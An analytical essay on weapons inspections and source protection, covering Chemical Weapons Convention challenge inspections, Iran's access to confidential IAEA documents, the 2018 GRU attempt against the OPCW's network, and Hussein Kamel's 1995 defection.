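Under Part X, the hosts of a challenge inspection may clear papers from offices, shroud equipment, log off computers and turn off instruments that display data. In exceptional cases they may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site. They may also limit the team to a number of rooms chosen at random. In the exercise, the hosts offered five of the laboratory's 15 rooms, drawn by room number. All five were empty and dimly lit. On the way out, the team leader noticed what looked like a high-security area down a hallway. The hosts refused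 to open it because it was not among the rooms drawn.

Random choice works well when a violation is spread over many similar rooms. If five of the 15 rooms held something forbidden, a draw of five would include at least one of them about 92 per cent of the time, compared with one time in three if only one room did. A secret laboratory is much more likely to be in a single room, and several participants thought random choice unsuitable for finding one. They would have preferred to walk the inspectors past every room with its door open and then let them choose five.

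The accused state still has to make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has covered or closed is unrelated to the suspected violation. For example, it might lift part of a shroud or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It may not invoke national security to hide a breach of the Convention. But a dispute over what counts as a reasonable effort could last much longer than the 84-hour inspection period.

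Chemical samples raise the same problem. The hosts in the exercise would not let the team sample drums that seemed to contain chemical waste, and offered water from the treatment plant instead. They also insisted on software that hides part of the results to protect trade secrets. At its strictest setting, this software reports only whether the sample contains any of the most tightly controlled chemicals. The chemist can't tell which one the machine detected, or even whether the machine is working properly. A new nerve agent not on the treaty's lists would not show up.

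Under managed access, a host hiding nerve agent could ask for the same protections as an honest host guarding a secret missile fuel. These protections limit what a spy can learn from a provoked inspection, but they also make genuine inspections less useful to the inspectorate.

### The requesting state's observer

The requesting state may ask to send an observer, who can be its own citizen or someone from a third state. The accused state should normally accept the observer, and the final report must record any refusal. The observer may travel to the boundary of the site and make recommendations to the inspectors, who must keep the observer informed of their findings. The accused state decides how far inside the observer may go. It must also give the observer a way to contact the requesting state's embassy throughout the inspection.

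The observer's role is the most obvious opening for espionage in the procedure. An observer works for one government and, as Tucker notes, does not have the inspectors' duty to protect sensitive data. In a British mock inspection, the organisers gave the person playing the observer a list of intelligence to collect. The hosts kept their secrets by confining the observer to a small room for the entire inspection, but they looked guilty when the observer called a press conference and accused them of hiding essential information.

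The observer can also have a legitimate reason to pass secret information to the inspectors, who need details to know which building to search first. A government may be unwilling to put that intelligence in a request that 41 states will read, but the observer can share it privately. The workshop advised leaving such details out of the final report, though the accused state will still see where the inspectors go first.

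### Why the United States gave up "anytime, anywhere"

The United States originally wanted much stronger inspections. Its 1984 draft treaty, which became known for the slogan "anytime, anywhere", gave states no right to refuse them. By 1991 it had backed away from this position, largely because foreign inspectors would have had the same right to enter American sites. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had secret programmes unrelated to chemical weapons to protect, and chemical companies had trade secrets.

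American law also complicated challenge inspections. Under the final text, a state must allow as much access as it can, taking into account its constitutional rules on property and searches. In the United States, the government needs a separate criminal warrant for each owner of a site who objects.

Britain had tried out inspections on its own government sites. John Walker of the Foreign Office told the workshop that inspectors could have some form of access to any building, however sensitive, as long as staff prepared it carefully. That experience supports the compromise in the Convention, under which an accused state must let the inspectors in but can negotiate over what they see.

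### Why no state has requested one

*Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program*, published by FDD, a Washington think tank that favours more pressure on Iran, reported in February 2026 that no member state had ever requested a challenge inspection. No request had come to light by early December. Before the 2002 workshop, the United States had accused Iran of violating the Convention and Cuba had accused the United States, but neither accuser asked for an inspection.

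FDD gives two main reasons why no member has requested a challenge inspection. Members fear that the accused state would refuse, and that it would retaliate with a request of its own. Retaliation is a serious worry for states with secret sites. Israel has signed the Convention but not ratified it, partly because other members could request inspections at its nuclear facilities. But most of the 193 members probably have few such secrets, and they haven't made a request either.

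Refusing a challenge inspection would break the Convention, but the OPCW cannot force a state to admit inspectors. The workshop's participants expected a guilty state to keep inspectors away from clear evidence, because refusing would do it less political damage than getting caught. The requesting state would then have spent much diplomatic effort without getting inspectors to the evidence, although a refusal might persuade some governments that the suspicion was justified.

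*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) argues that states do not invoke challenge inspections when a great power protects the violator, and that an AI treaty should have automatic triggers instead. The voting rules complicate this explanation, because a great power could not stop an inspection without persuading some thirty other states to vote with it. Its protection would matter more afterwards, when the Council decided how to respond to a violation.

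Governments also have to consider whether requesting an inspection will expose their sources. In the exercise, the inspectors' mandate listed "a report by a U.S. citizen and photographs" among the grounds for suspicion, and the team had to present that mandate to the accused state on arrival. The United States had cut off relations with the country years earlier, so the state's counterintelligence officers probably had few Americans to consider. They could find out which of them had recently left and whom they had met. The paediatrician did not know the worker's name, but that might not have protected the worker for long.

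Syria kept part of its arsenal hidden after joining the Convention in 2013, and the lack of a challenge inspection may have helped it do so. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argued that the United States and its allies should have requested one instead of bombing the country in April 2018. After President Bashar Assad fell in 2024, the new government opened undeclared sites, and the OPCW announced in May 2026 that dozens of chemical bombs and rockets had been found, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). It is uncertain whether inspectors would have found these weapons under Assad, who would have had five days to move them.

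The new government's cooperation also made a challenge inspection unnecessary. The OPCW (2026) describes a visit to a Syrian military base in January 2026, after the two sides had postponed it in 2025 because the area was unsafe. The OPCW asked the Syrian authorities in advance to leave the suspicious items where they were, a request that would have made little sense under Assad.

The most convincing explanation for non-use is that a request carries large risks for little benefit. A violator has time to clean up, an inconclusive result lets it claim innocence, and the evidence in the request may expose an informer. In the exercise, the accused state used the lack of proof to demand compensation for lost profits and bad publicity. Non-use has also discouraged later requests. By 2002, workshop participants already thought that challenge inspections could not be called a normal part of the system,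 and that governments expected the first one to expose a clear violation.

No state has abused the procedure either, but the safeguards may be only a small part of the reason. A spy would also face the long notice, the shrouds and the publicity, and might have easier ways to get the same information.

### The Russian team outside OPCW headquarters

In April 2018, according to the Dutch government, Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, tried to break into the OPCW's computer network. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The Hague* reports that four GRU officers flew from Moscow to Amsterdam on 10 April with diplomatic passports, and that an embassy employee met them at the airport. The next day they rented a Citroën C3, and Dutch counterintelligence noticed them during its regular work. Information from a partner service then helped it work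 out that they were scouting for a close-range hack, and by 12 April it knew that their target was the OPCW.

On Friday 13 April the four men parked at the Marriott Hotel next to the OPCW building, with the back of the car facing it. The boot held equipment for breaking into the OPCW's wireless network, identifying users and capturing their login details, with the antenna under a jacket. The equipment was running when Dutch officers intervened at a quarter to five, and the Netherlands expelled the men that day. One of them had a receipt for a taxi to the airport in Moscow from a street at the back entrance of a GRU barracks.

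DutchNews.nl (2018) reported that the OPCW's security had not been breached. The Russian Foreign Ministry denied all the allegations, according to a CBS News report quoted by the blog Joe.My.God. (2018), but this denial does not explain the antenna. The Dutch published photographs and documents to support their account.

It is less clear what the men were looking for. The OPCW was then investigating the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in England. Dutch officials said they did not know whether the operation was connected to that investigation, according to Dawn's *Dutch 'thwart Russian cyber attack on chemical weapons watchdog'*. But the team also had train tickets to Switzerland for 17 April, and one laptop held research on an OPCW-accredited laboratory in Spiez that investigates chemical weapons. This suggests they were interested in the results of chemical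 tests.

Nobody has suggested that the intruders in the car park were after an informer's name, but stolen logins could expose one. A state that can read an inspectorate's files does not need to send probing tips and interpret the replies. Compartmentalization would limit the damage to what the owner of each login could see, but one of those owners might be the officer who keeps the names of sources. The OPCW also depended on its host country's counterintelligence service to catch the intruders. An inspectorate in a country whose service was weaker, or sympathised with the intruders, might never have known they were there.

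## Iran and the files of the International Atomic Energy Agency, 2004–2026

Dutch officers stopped the Russian team outside the OPCW before it could read anything. Iran seems to have had more success against the IAEA. Papers that Israel took from Tehran in 2018 suggest that Iranian officials were reading the IAEA's confidential documents about Iran by 2004. Iran complains that the IAEA accuses it on the basis of evidence the agency won't hand over.

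Most of the tips in this dispute came from governments, so the case is weak evidence of how the IAEA would treat a letter from a lone insider. It is better evidence of what an accused state does when it can see the inspectors' file, and of how that state can exploit being denied access.

### Eighteen questions about Arak

In May 2004 the IAEA planned to inspect a heavy-water production site near Arak, south-west of Tehran. Some reactors use heavy water, and it can help a state make plutonium for weapons. Three days before the visit, Iran's intelligence service warned senior officials to prepare. It also circulated an internal IAEA document containing what the inspectors knew about the site and 18 questions they meant to ask, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran said to have utilized confidential IAEA papers*. Ali Shamkhani, then the defence minister, received scans of 27 pages, according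 to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran nuclear files Mossad seized in 2018 included stolen IAEA records*.

The inspectors' questions were far more useful than the date of their visit, which may not have been much of a secret. Suppose a state has ten things to hide and inspectors have found out about some of them. The state gets caught lying if it denies something the inspectors can prove, and it gives away a secret if it confesses to something they didn't know about. If it tossed a coin to decide whether to admit each of the ten, it would avoid both mistakes about once in a thousand attempts. With the inspectors' notes, it doesn't have to guess.

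David Albright, a former UN weapons inspector who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, made the same point when the story came out. Iran could admit what the IAEA already knew, volunteer what it would soon discover anyway, and "better hide what the IAEA does not yet know". In 1995, by contrast, Iraq had to guess what the defector Hussein Kamel had told inspectors.

Other papers in the set concern a company that Iran presented as the civilian operator of a uranium mine. Iranian records showed that the company had ceased to exist in December 2001. One document contains an order to change the date to May 2003, which let Iran tell the IAEA that the company had done the work and that the mine had nothing to do with the military. Inspectors might ask why the records had changed, so a senior official pressed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist in charge of Iran's weapons work,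 for a "scenario" to explain it. Fakhrizadeh also received a 114-page set of IAEA reports on Iran's uranium conversion, the chemical processing that comes before enrichment.

Leaked questions can expose informers, as can a pointed letter or visit, but none of the published accounts reports that Iran found an informer this way.

All these details come from a single newspaper article, whose source was an intelligence service with an interest in the story. *Iran Used Secret U.N. Records To Evade Nuclear Probes* (Norman and Rasmussen, 2022) describes papers that The Wall Street Journal received from "a Middle East intelligence agency" in a country opposed to Iran's nuclear programme. The papers came from an archive of about 110,000 documents that Israeli agents had removed from a building in Tehran in January 2018. When the article appeared in May 2022, talks on reviving the 2015 nuclear deal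 with Iran had stalled. Israel opposed the deal, and its prime minister immediately used the article to demand action from the IAEA's board.

A former IAEA official told the newspaper that the IAEA documents were authentic. This is good evidence about the IAEA's own pages but weaker evidence about the handwritten Persian notes that accompanied them, which a former official in Vienna could hardly vouch for. The notes are the evidence that Iranian officials read the pages and planned their answers. According to the notes, Iran obtained the material through unspecified "intelligence methods", which could mean a spy on the IAEA's staff, a hidden microphone or a friendly diplomat from a member state.

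### The IAEA's finding and Iran's reply

Three years later the IAEA made a similar accusation itself. In a confidential report of 31 May 2025, which Reuters saw, it told member states that it had "conclusive evidence" of Iran collecting and analysing highly confidential IAEA documents. NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*, which carries the Reuters story, quotes IAEA director general Rafael Grossi as saying that the matter "dates to a few years ago". *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) says that the documents included questions inspectors intended to ask at coming inspections, and notes that the IAEA did not discuss how Iran had obtained them.

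The finding may not be independent of the newspaper story. Albright and colleagues also write that the IAEA has the whole of the archive Israel seized, so its analysts may have recognised the agency's own documents there. A journalist asked Grossi whether the documents were originally Iranian ones that Israel had seized and passed on. He said they were not, and added that the IAEA receives documents from member states and makes its own assessments. He made clear whose documents they were, but not how the IAEA learned that Iran had them.

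Even so, Iran probably did have the documents. The IAEA's finding is evidence that no newspaper could provide, because the agency can compare a page with its own original and has no obvious reason to publicize a failure of its own security.

Iran called the accusation slander. Its *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), dated 3 June, says that the IAEA presented no "substantiated proof or document" and demands that the agency withdraw the charge. The reply does not discuss any particular document or explain how one might have reached Tehran. But the complaint about proof is hard for the IAEA to answer, because proving the charge in public would mean releasing confidential documents and perhaps revealing who had shown the agency that Iran had them.

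### Documents Iran could look at but not keep

Iran had been making the same complaint about evidence since 2008. The dispute began over material that a member state had brought to the IAEA's attention in 2005, which the agency called the "alleged studies" documentation. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011), it ran to more than a thousand pages of letters, reports, slides, videos and engineering drawings. It appeared to show Iran working on a uranium compound known as green salt, testing high explosives and redesigning the nose of its Shahab-3 missile to carry a new payload. Together, these activities would fit a nuclear weapons programme.

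The IAEA did not name the supplier in that report, but Iran's ambassador to the agency, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, said in a speech to its board that all but one of the documents came from the United States. The speech appears in Iran Watch's *U.S. Ignores Outcome of IAEA Technical Examination of its Allegations* (2008).

In the first months of 2008, IAEA officials showed Iranian experts part of the collection on a screen. Soltanieh counted 86 pages. The Iranians took notes over three days but could not have copies because, according to Soltanieh, Washington had refused permission. The IAEA gave them a list of the documents, and Soltanieh believed they had seen everything. If the collection already had a thousand pages, they had seen less than a tenth of it, though some of the pages may have arrived later.

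Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, was plainly unhappy with the arrangement. In *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board* (2008), he told the governors that his staff had received much of the material only in electronic form and "unfortunately" had no authority to pass on copies. He thought that releasing the papers that would not help anybody build a weapon would "clearly help" the investigation. In another *Introductory Statement* to the board, he called on the states that had supplied the documents to let him share them with Iran.

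Neither Soltanieh nor ElBaradei gave Washington's reasons for withholding copies from Iran. Besides guarding weapons secrets, the most likely reason is to protect whoever had obtained the papers. A copy can carry a routing stamp, a handwritten correction or the wording of an early draft. An investigator in Tehran could compare those details with the ministry's files and work out whose copy had gone missing. Showing the pages on a screen makes the source harder to trace, but the Iranians could still write down names, dates and subjects.

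Soltanieh argued that the documents were forgeries. He said that the few letters among them did not follow the defence ministry's format, that no page carried a classification mark, and that only some Persian words linked the documents to Iran. He also said that Iran could easily prove they were fabricated if it had the originals. These points deserve some weight, but the missing marks are ambiguous. A forger might forget to add them, but an intelligence service might also remove them from a genuine document to protect its source, and the more it removes, the more the document will look like a fake.

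### How the IAEA tested the material

The IAEA could do little testing of paper or ink because so much of the material had reached it as computer files. It repeatedly asked the supplying state what forensic tests it had run and where the information had come from. Its analysts also judged whether the contents were consistent with each other. They found technically complex research that developed over time, along with the everyday correspondence a real programme would generate.

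The IAEA then looked for evidence from other sources. More than ten other member states supplied records of purchases, payments, foreign travel and safety arrangements. The IAEA added scientific papers, satellite images, its own inspection results and Iran's answers. It also interviewed people who had been involved, including a member of the smuggling network that had sold Iran enrichment technology.

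A member state reported that Iran had a design for setting off a shell of explosive at many points at once, which squeezes the core of a bomb evenly. The IAEA established independently that such a design existed and which country it came from, and states with nuclear weapons confirmed that some known weapons used it. These findings did not show that Iran had the design. But the IAEA had strong indications that a foreign expert had helped Iran work on such a design, and it confirmed through three separate routes that he had been in Iran from about 1996 to 2002. Officially, he was there to help make tiny industrial diamonds with explosives.

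One of the three routes was the expert himself, who had met IAEA staff. The 2011 report omits his name but gives his speciality, the dates of his stay, the subject of his lectures and the fact that he had spent much of his career in his own country's weapons programme. Iran had hosted him and almost certainly recognised him from these details. The IAEA concealed his identity much less well than those of the governments that helped it. Leaving out the details could have protected him, but would have given other governments less reason to believe the claim.

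The IAEA concluded that the information was "overall, credible", which leaves room for individual documents to be false. Some people at the agency apparently thought that some were. Common Dreams (2009) published a critic's account of a fierce struggle between two IAEA departments. According to this account, in early 2008 the agency had obtained hard evidence that somebody had fraudulently altered a key document, and some officials wanted it to announce that it could not vouch for the collection. The writer was openly sceptical of the case against Iran, but disagreement inside the IAEA over such material would not be surprising.

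Agreement among more than ten governments is also weaker evidence than it seems, since some may have shared a source. Iran's confirmation of some of the names, places and organisations in the documents is better evidence, although a competent forger would have used real names. The IAEA's interviews and inspections are the strongest part of the case, because they don't depend on the state that supplied the collection.

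### How Iran used the refusal

Iran answered the 2008 presentation with 117 pages, mostly about form and format. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), Iran maintained that it could not prove the documents were forged without copies. The IAEA then tried to get round this by asking Iran to mark which parts of the documents were accurate and which were invented. It also asked to see the originals of letters and contracts involving an Iranian company, Kimia Maadan, which Iran acknowledged existed. An original from Iran's own files would allow a comparison without exposing anybody's source.

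Iran did not provide the originals. It objected that a full answer would reveal secrets about its missiles and other conventional weapons. The IAEA offered to discuss ways of protecting those secrets, similar to managed access at a chemical plant, but the offer led to no progress.

The refusal to hand over copies helped Iran most by giving it a reason to stop talking. Iran and the IAEA had agreed in 2007 on a work plan for settling their disputes. Soltanieh argued that the plan obliged the IAEA to deliver the documents, so Iran had kept its side of the bargain and the IAEA had not. Iran also declined to discuss purchases by its military institutes until the alleged studies were resolved, so the lack of copies blocked those questions too. After August 2008 Iran did not engage substantively with the IAEA on these matters. In 2011 the head of its atomic energy organisation offered to take new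 questions, but only if the IAEA first declared the work plan complete.

One of Soltanieh's arguments is difficult to dismiss. He said that the United States produced more documents just as the IAEA was finishing a report in 2008, and that this threatened to make the process endless. The accused state has no way to close a file if a supplier can keep adding to it. The supplier also decides what the accused state may see, and Soltanieh asked the board whether one member should be able to give the IAEA instructions about that.

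Copies of the documents probably wouldn't have settled the matter, because Iran could have disputed a printout as easily as a slide, and it turned down other ways of testing the documents. But being refused copies gave Iran an objection that even the head of the IAEA partly shared, and other governments took it up. When the IAEA suggested in 2011 that Iran had worked on a weapon, Russia protested, and its diplomats complained for years about "intelligence-driven" inspections, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2012), a Washington think tank.

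### Claims and photographs new to Iran in 2025

The IAEA report of May 2025 revived the argument. Most of the report concerned four sites where the IAEA believed Iran had once used or stored undeclared nuclear material. Iran replied that it was hearing some of the claims for the first time, including those about a disc of uranium metal at Lavisan-Shian, a former military research centre in Tehran, and cylinders of uranium gas at Varamin, which the IAEA considered a secret pilot plant. The IAEA had also found that uranium particles from a warehouse at Turquzabad matched particles from a declared laboratory. Iran said it "has not received any information whatsoever" about the match.

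Iran also objected when the IAEA referred to pictures of Turquzabad in the Iranian media from before the site became widely known. It denied that any existed and said the IAEA should have shown such a picture if it had one. It dismissed other photographs, of what the IAEA took to be neutron detectors at a test site near Marivan, as doubtful material from Israel.

The need to protect informers can't explain all of this secrecy. A newspaper picture has no secret source, and the particle results came from the IAEA's own sampling. If Iran's account is right, the IAEA could have shown both to Iran without endangering anyone.

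The IAEA had another reason for caution, because its questions give a state time to clean up. It first asked for access to the Marivan site in 2019. According to Albright and colleagues, Iran then hastily razed part of the site, and inspectors did not get in until August 2020. Iran said scrap-metal scavengers had demolished an abandoned building. Inspectors still found man-made uranium particles there, as they did at Varamin and Turquzabad.

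The particles corroborate Israel's documents without depending on them. Iran could not call the particles forged, so it blamed sabotage at Varamin and Turquzabad and offered to give more information about the saboteurs. Sabotage is possible in principle, but a saboteur would have had to contaminate places that the documents had separately linked to the same programme.

Iran had also made a legal argument, quoted in Russia in Global Affairs, that "merely forwarding some papers" based on fabricated intelligence did not entitle the IAEA to make requests. If the IAEA accepted this, an accused state could refuse an inspection by disputing the tip, which would prevent inspectors from testing it on site. Iran let inspectors into two of the sites in 2020 but described this as a voluntary gesture.

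### Who controls third-party information

A state that gives the IAEA information about another state can decide who else sees it and in what form, a restriction beyond the agency's usual need-to-know rule. Even as director general, ElBaradei could not give Iran a copy of material restricted in this way.

The supplier can also restrict the IAEA's own analysts. In its 2011 report, the IAEA distinguished between information that states had given it and information it had been able to "examine directly". It learned of the link between the green salt project and the missile work from documents that it "was shown". Its experts also got access to computer files that a member state had seized from the smuggling network. At times, then, the analysts may have been in much the same position as the Iranians who were shown material on a screen, although the analysts could go back and question the supplier.

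Like compartmentalization, these limits make it harder for analysts to tell whether two reports are independent. Russia in Global Affairs argues that the IAEA lacks procedures that its members understand and trust for handling third-party information. The criticism is fair even if the documents are genuine. A lone insider would have less protection than a government, because the insider could veto the use of a tip only if the IAEA agreed to ask first.

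### No recorded probing tip

None of these accounts describes Iran sending a probing tip, and it had little need to send one if it was already reading the inspectors' questions.

The governments that supply intelligence are better placed to learn from the IAEA's reactions. When the agency asked the supplier of the alleged studies about forensics and sources, it revealed what its analysts doubted and which gaps they wanted to fill. A supplier could use this to improve the next batch of documents, whether genuine or forged. These accounts contain no evidence that the United States handed anything over for that purpose, but it would have learned something from the questions anyway.

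### Iran's charge that the IAEA helps its enemies

Iran accuses the IAEA of accepting false evidence from Israeli intelligence and of letting Iranian secrets leak. In its June 2025 reply, it claimed that the main findings rested entirely on documents from Israel, which it accused of sabotaging its facilities and killing its scientists. In a letter that the IAEA circulated in 2021, Iran had complained of two decades of failures to protect confidential information. *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026), from the Iranian state news agency IRNA, reports the stronger claim that leaks had helped saboteurs attack sites under IAEA inspection.

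In the one incident on record, on 14 May 2025, two inspectors at the Fordow enrichment plant kept some pages describing the inside of the building, which they should have left there, and took them to Vienna. The IAEA returned the pages on 26 May and said it regretted the oversight, according to its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It insisted that the pages did not compromise the plant's security and that nobody had breached confidentiality. Less than three weeks later Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and Fordow was among those hit. In August Iran barred the two inspectors.

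The public evidence does not support the charge that the IAEA works for Israeli intelligence, though Iran's suspicion is understandable. Nothing in the IAEA's account suggests that Israel saw the pages, and Israel had shown in 2018 that it could get documents out of Iran without an inspector's help.

The argument is stronger in a more modest form that doesn't require a spy. Iran Daily published an article in December 2025 arguing that anything inspectors learned in wartime would go to the IAEA's board, from there to governments, and then to Iran's enemies. The United States, which had joined Israel's attack in June, sits on the board. In November the board asked the IAEA to report the locations, quantities and enrichment levels of Iran's uranium. Inspectors normally report such information, but after the bombing Iran could read the request as a demand for a list of targets.

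### The suspension and the position in late 2026

Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA on 2 July 2025, about a week after the war ended. Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026) attributes the suspension to security concerns and the IAEA's failure to condemn the attacks. Under the law, inspections could resume only when Iran's Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions had been met. The IAEA replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

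In Cairo that September, Iran and the IAEA agreed on inspection procedures. Iran ended the agreement on 20 November, the day the board asked for the uranium report. In February 2026 it told the IAEA that normal inspections were legally untenable and would conflict with its security, as the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

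By November 2026 Iran had still not let inspectors into the sites bombed in June 2025. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. The IAEA could not account for 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade. It also did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had told it about in June 2025. Inspectors were due there on the day the bombing began.

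At the board's November meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran said that talks on inspections could not go ahead while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites, and that it would resume its obligations when conditions allowed.

Iran also wrote to the IAEA about a new American offer of up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. According to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), Iran stressed in the letter that nobody should disclose or exploit what the IAEA knew. Iran may have been thinking of inspectors and analysts, who know a great deal about the programme and could be tempted to sell that information.

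The large American reward also gives an Iranian engineer who knows where the uranium is a reason to tell the United States rather than the IAEA, which would pay nothing. American officials would then decide whether to share the information with the IAEA and whether the agency could keep a copy.

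## Hussein Kamel's defection from Iraq in 1995

Lieutenant General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had for years run the weapons programmes that UNSCOM, the UN inspectorate in Iraq, was trying to uncover. When he fled to Jordan in August 1995, his government immediately knew who had defected, but not what he would say or to whom. Iran was in the opposite position in 2004, if it really had the inspectors' questions about Arak in advance.

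Unlike an anonymous engineer, Kamel was publicly known and living as a guest of Jordan's King Hussein. His case is therefore much more useful for studying how a state behaves when it has to guess what a source has revealed than for studying how to hide a source.

### Fifteen days in August

Iraq threatened throughout the summer to end its cooperation with the inspectors, and in July it gave the Security Council until 31 August to make progress towards lifting sanctions. On 4 August it gave Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's chairman, what it called a full, final and complete disclosure of its biological programme, which denied that Iraq had ever put biological agents into weapons. These dates come from UNSCOM's October report to the Council, the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995).

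Kamel left Baghdad on 7 August and reached Amman the next day. On 13 August Ekeus received a letter from General Amer Rashid al-Ubeidi, Iraq's oil minister, inviting him back to Baghdad. According to the letter, the government had discovered that Kamel had been hiding information from the inspectors and ordering technical staff to keep quiet. The next day Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, dropped the deadline. Ekeus was packing for Jordan when Aziz telephoned and begged him to come to Baghdad first. "He was almost hysterical," Ekeus recalled in the Los Angeles Times article *Regime's Priority Was Blueprints, Not Arsenal, Defector Told U.N* (2003).

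Ekeus went to Baghdad first, arriving on 17 August. That evening Iraqi officials withdrew the declaration they had made 13 days earlier and admitted that Iraq had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents just before the 1991 war. Over the next two days they also admitted that Iraq had made its own engines for Scud-type missiles. Ekeus did not interview Kamel until 22 August, five days after Iraq's largest admission.

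Iraq was reacting to what Kamel might say. He knew about almost everything, so it was safest to assume he would reveal it. A less senior defector would probably have had a smaller effect, because a state that knows a defector has seen only one warehouse can admit to that warehouse and conceal the rest.

Iraq also tried to work out from American behaviour what Kamel had said. The Wilson Center's *Report by the Director of Iraq's Intelligence Service on the Defection* (1995) records the conclusions of an intelligence service committee that met on 28 August. The committee cited American troop movements, military exercises in Jordan and Kuwait, and the delayed return of an aircraft carrier, and concluded that Kamel had told the Americans about an Iraqi plan to attack Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. It may have been right, since he had described such a plan to the UN inspectors six days before the meeting.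 But the committee also fitted events from before the defection into the same plot, including hostile American statements in July, which suggests that it was reading too much into American behaviour.

### The boxes in the chicken house

On 20 August, at the end of his visit to Baghdad, Ekeus complained publicly that Iraq had not handed over a single document. Soon afterwards General Amer suggested that Ekeus stop on the way to the airfield at a farm that Amer said had belonged to Kamel. The inspectors found boxes of papers, microfiches, computer disks and videotapes in a locked chicken house there, along with some banned components. There were more than half a million pages, mostly about the nuclear programme. Iraq had claimed that it destroyed all such documents in 1991.

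Ekeus told the Los Angeles Times that he did not believe the story about the farm and thought Iraq was trying to make Kamel less useful to the inspectors. The Independent's *Iraqi spy in arms inspection team* cites sources in Amman who said a farm worker had reported that Iraqi security forces put the papers there only on 11 August. This account is third-hand, but Iraq's own later statements also undermine the farm story. Officials admitted that in 1991 a "high authority" had ordered the directors of weapons sites to pack up their important documents for the special security organisations. The boxes also contained nothing from the headquarters of the Military Industrialization Corporation, which Kamel had run, and that would be strange if the papers were his private hoard.

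Blaming Kamel probably made it easier for Iraqi officials to hand over the documents and withdraw four years of false statements, because they did not have to admit that they themselves had lied.

### What Kamel told the inspectors

The interview with Kamel in Amman began at 7.50 in the evening and lasted about three hours. Ekeus, Maurizio Zifferero of the IAEA, Nikita Smidovich of UNSCOM and an interpreter were present. Smidovich's notes survive as UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995).

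Kamel's most important claim was that Iraq no longer had any banned weapons: "All weapons - biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed." He said he had ordered the destruction of the chemical weapons himself. According to him, Iraq had kept the blueprints and moulds for making missiles, and two Scud launchers were hidden with the Special Guards, in the same place as computer disks about the nuclear programme. He also described buried nuclear equipment that had turned up during digging at a site called Sodash, and confirmed that Iraq had developed its centrifuges at Rashdiyah, a site it was still concealing.

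Kamel could also help the inspectors identify forged documents. Zifferero showed him a document supposedly sent to him by a member of a special committee, whose first page had arrived by fax in April. Kamel said it was false before Zifferero told him that the inspectors had reached the same conclusion, which made this a fair test. Kamel then added that the document was full of mistakes.

Much of the interview was less careful. When Kamel said that Iraq had made very few biological warheads for missiles, Ekeus asked, "25?", and Kamel said yes. Iraq had given that number five days earlier, so his agreement added little. Zifferero supplied the name of one nuclear site, and Smidovich suggested the name of a scientist whom Kamel could not remember. Such prompts can help a tired man remember, but they make it hard to tell whether he is confirming a fact or just going along with the question.

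Kamel was also wrong, or less than frank, about some things. He said Iraq had ended its programme to make the nerve agent VX after the Iran-Iraq war of 1980 to 1988. UNSCOM concluded from the farm documents that the programme had continued until December 1990.

In questioning Kamel, the inspectors also revealed what they knew. For example, Smidovich mentioned that UNSCOM had a copy of an agreement between Iraq and Ukraine. Six months later, in February 1996, Kamel and his brother drove back to Iraq. Iraqi exiles had shown little interest in leading a revolt with him, the foreign visitors had stopped coming, and Saddam had promised to forgive him. At the border, armed men separated the brothers from their wives and children. Iraqi media reported that members of their own tribe then killed the two men in a gunfight over the family's honour. If Iraqi officers questioned Kamel before he died,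 they could have learned what the inspectors had asked him.

### The interpreter

In a popular version of the Amman meeting, Kamel exposed an Iraqi spy. The Independent took the story from the German magazine Der Spiegel and attributed the details to Jordanian security sources. Kamel supposedly asked the UN team's translator whether he was a Syrian called Tanous, then told Ekeus he would not speak in front of one of his own agents. The Heritage Foundation's 2002 account of the inspections repeats the claim.

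Smidovich's note does not support the story. It identifies the interpreter as a person from the court of Jordan's king and records no refusal or warning about a spy. Both accounts could still be true if Kamel objected before the note begins and the palace lent someone to replace the translator. The hosts may also have provided an interpreter from the start. Ekeus's spokesman did not deny the story, but called the allegation serious and said that UNSCOM was investigating it. Kamel probably did accuse the translator at some point, but that does not prove that the translator was a spy.

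The danger is real either way, because an interpreter hears everything. Compartmentalization can keep a source's name from an imagery analyst, but not from the person translating the source's answers. An Iraqi agent working as the interpreter would have learned what the source revealed and, from the questions, what the inspectors already knew. Kamel was unusually well placed to object because he might recognise Iraqi agents, whereas an engineer meeting inspectors for the first time would not know whom to distrust.

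The interpreter was on loan from the Jordanian court, so another government heard the whole conversation. This mattered little with Kamel, whom Jordanian intelligence was questioning anyway, but it could be disastrous for a source nobody else knew about. Kamel also called in a companion, Major Ezzeddin, to talk about missile moulds once hidden on the major's farm. The major first learned of the two launchers when he heard Kamel discussing them. An inspectorate would do better to hire and vet its own interpreters, let the source reject one before the meeting, and bring in other witnesses separately.

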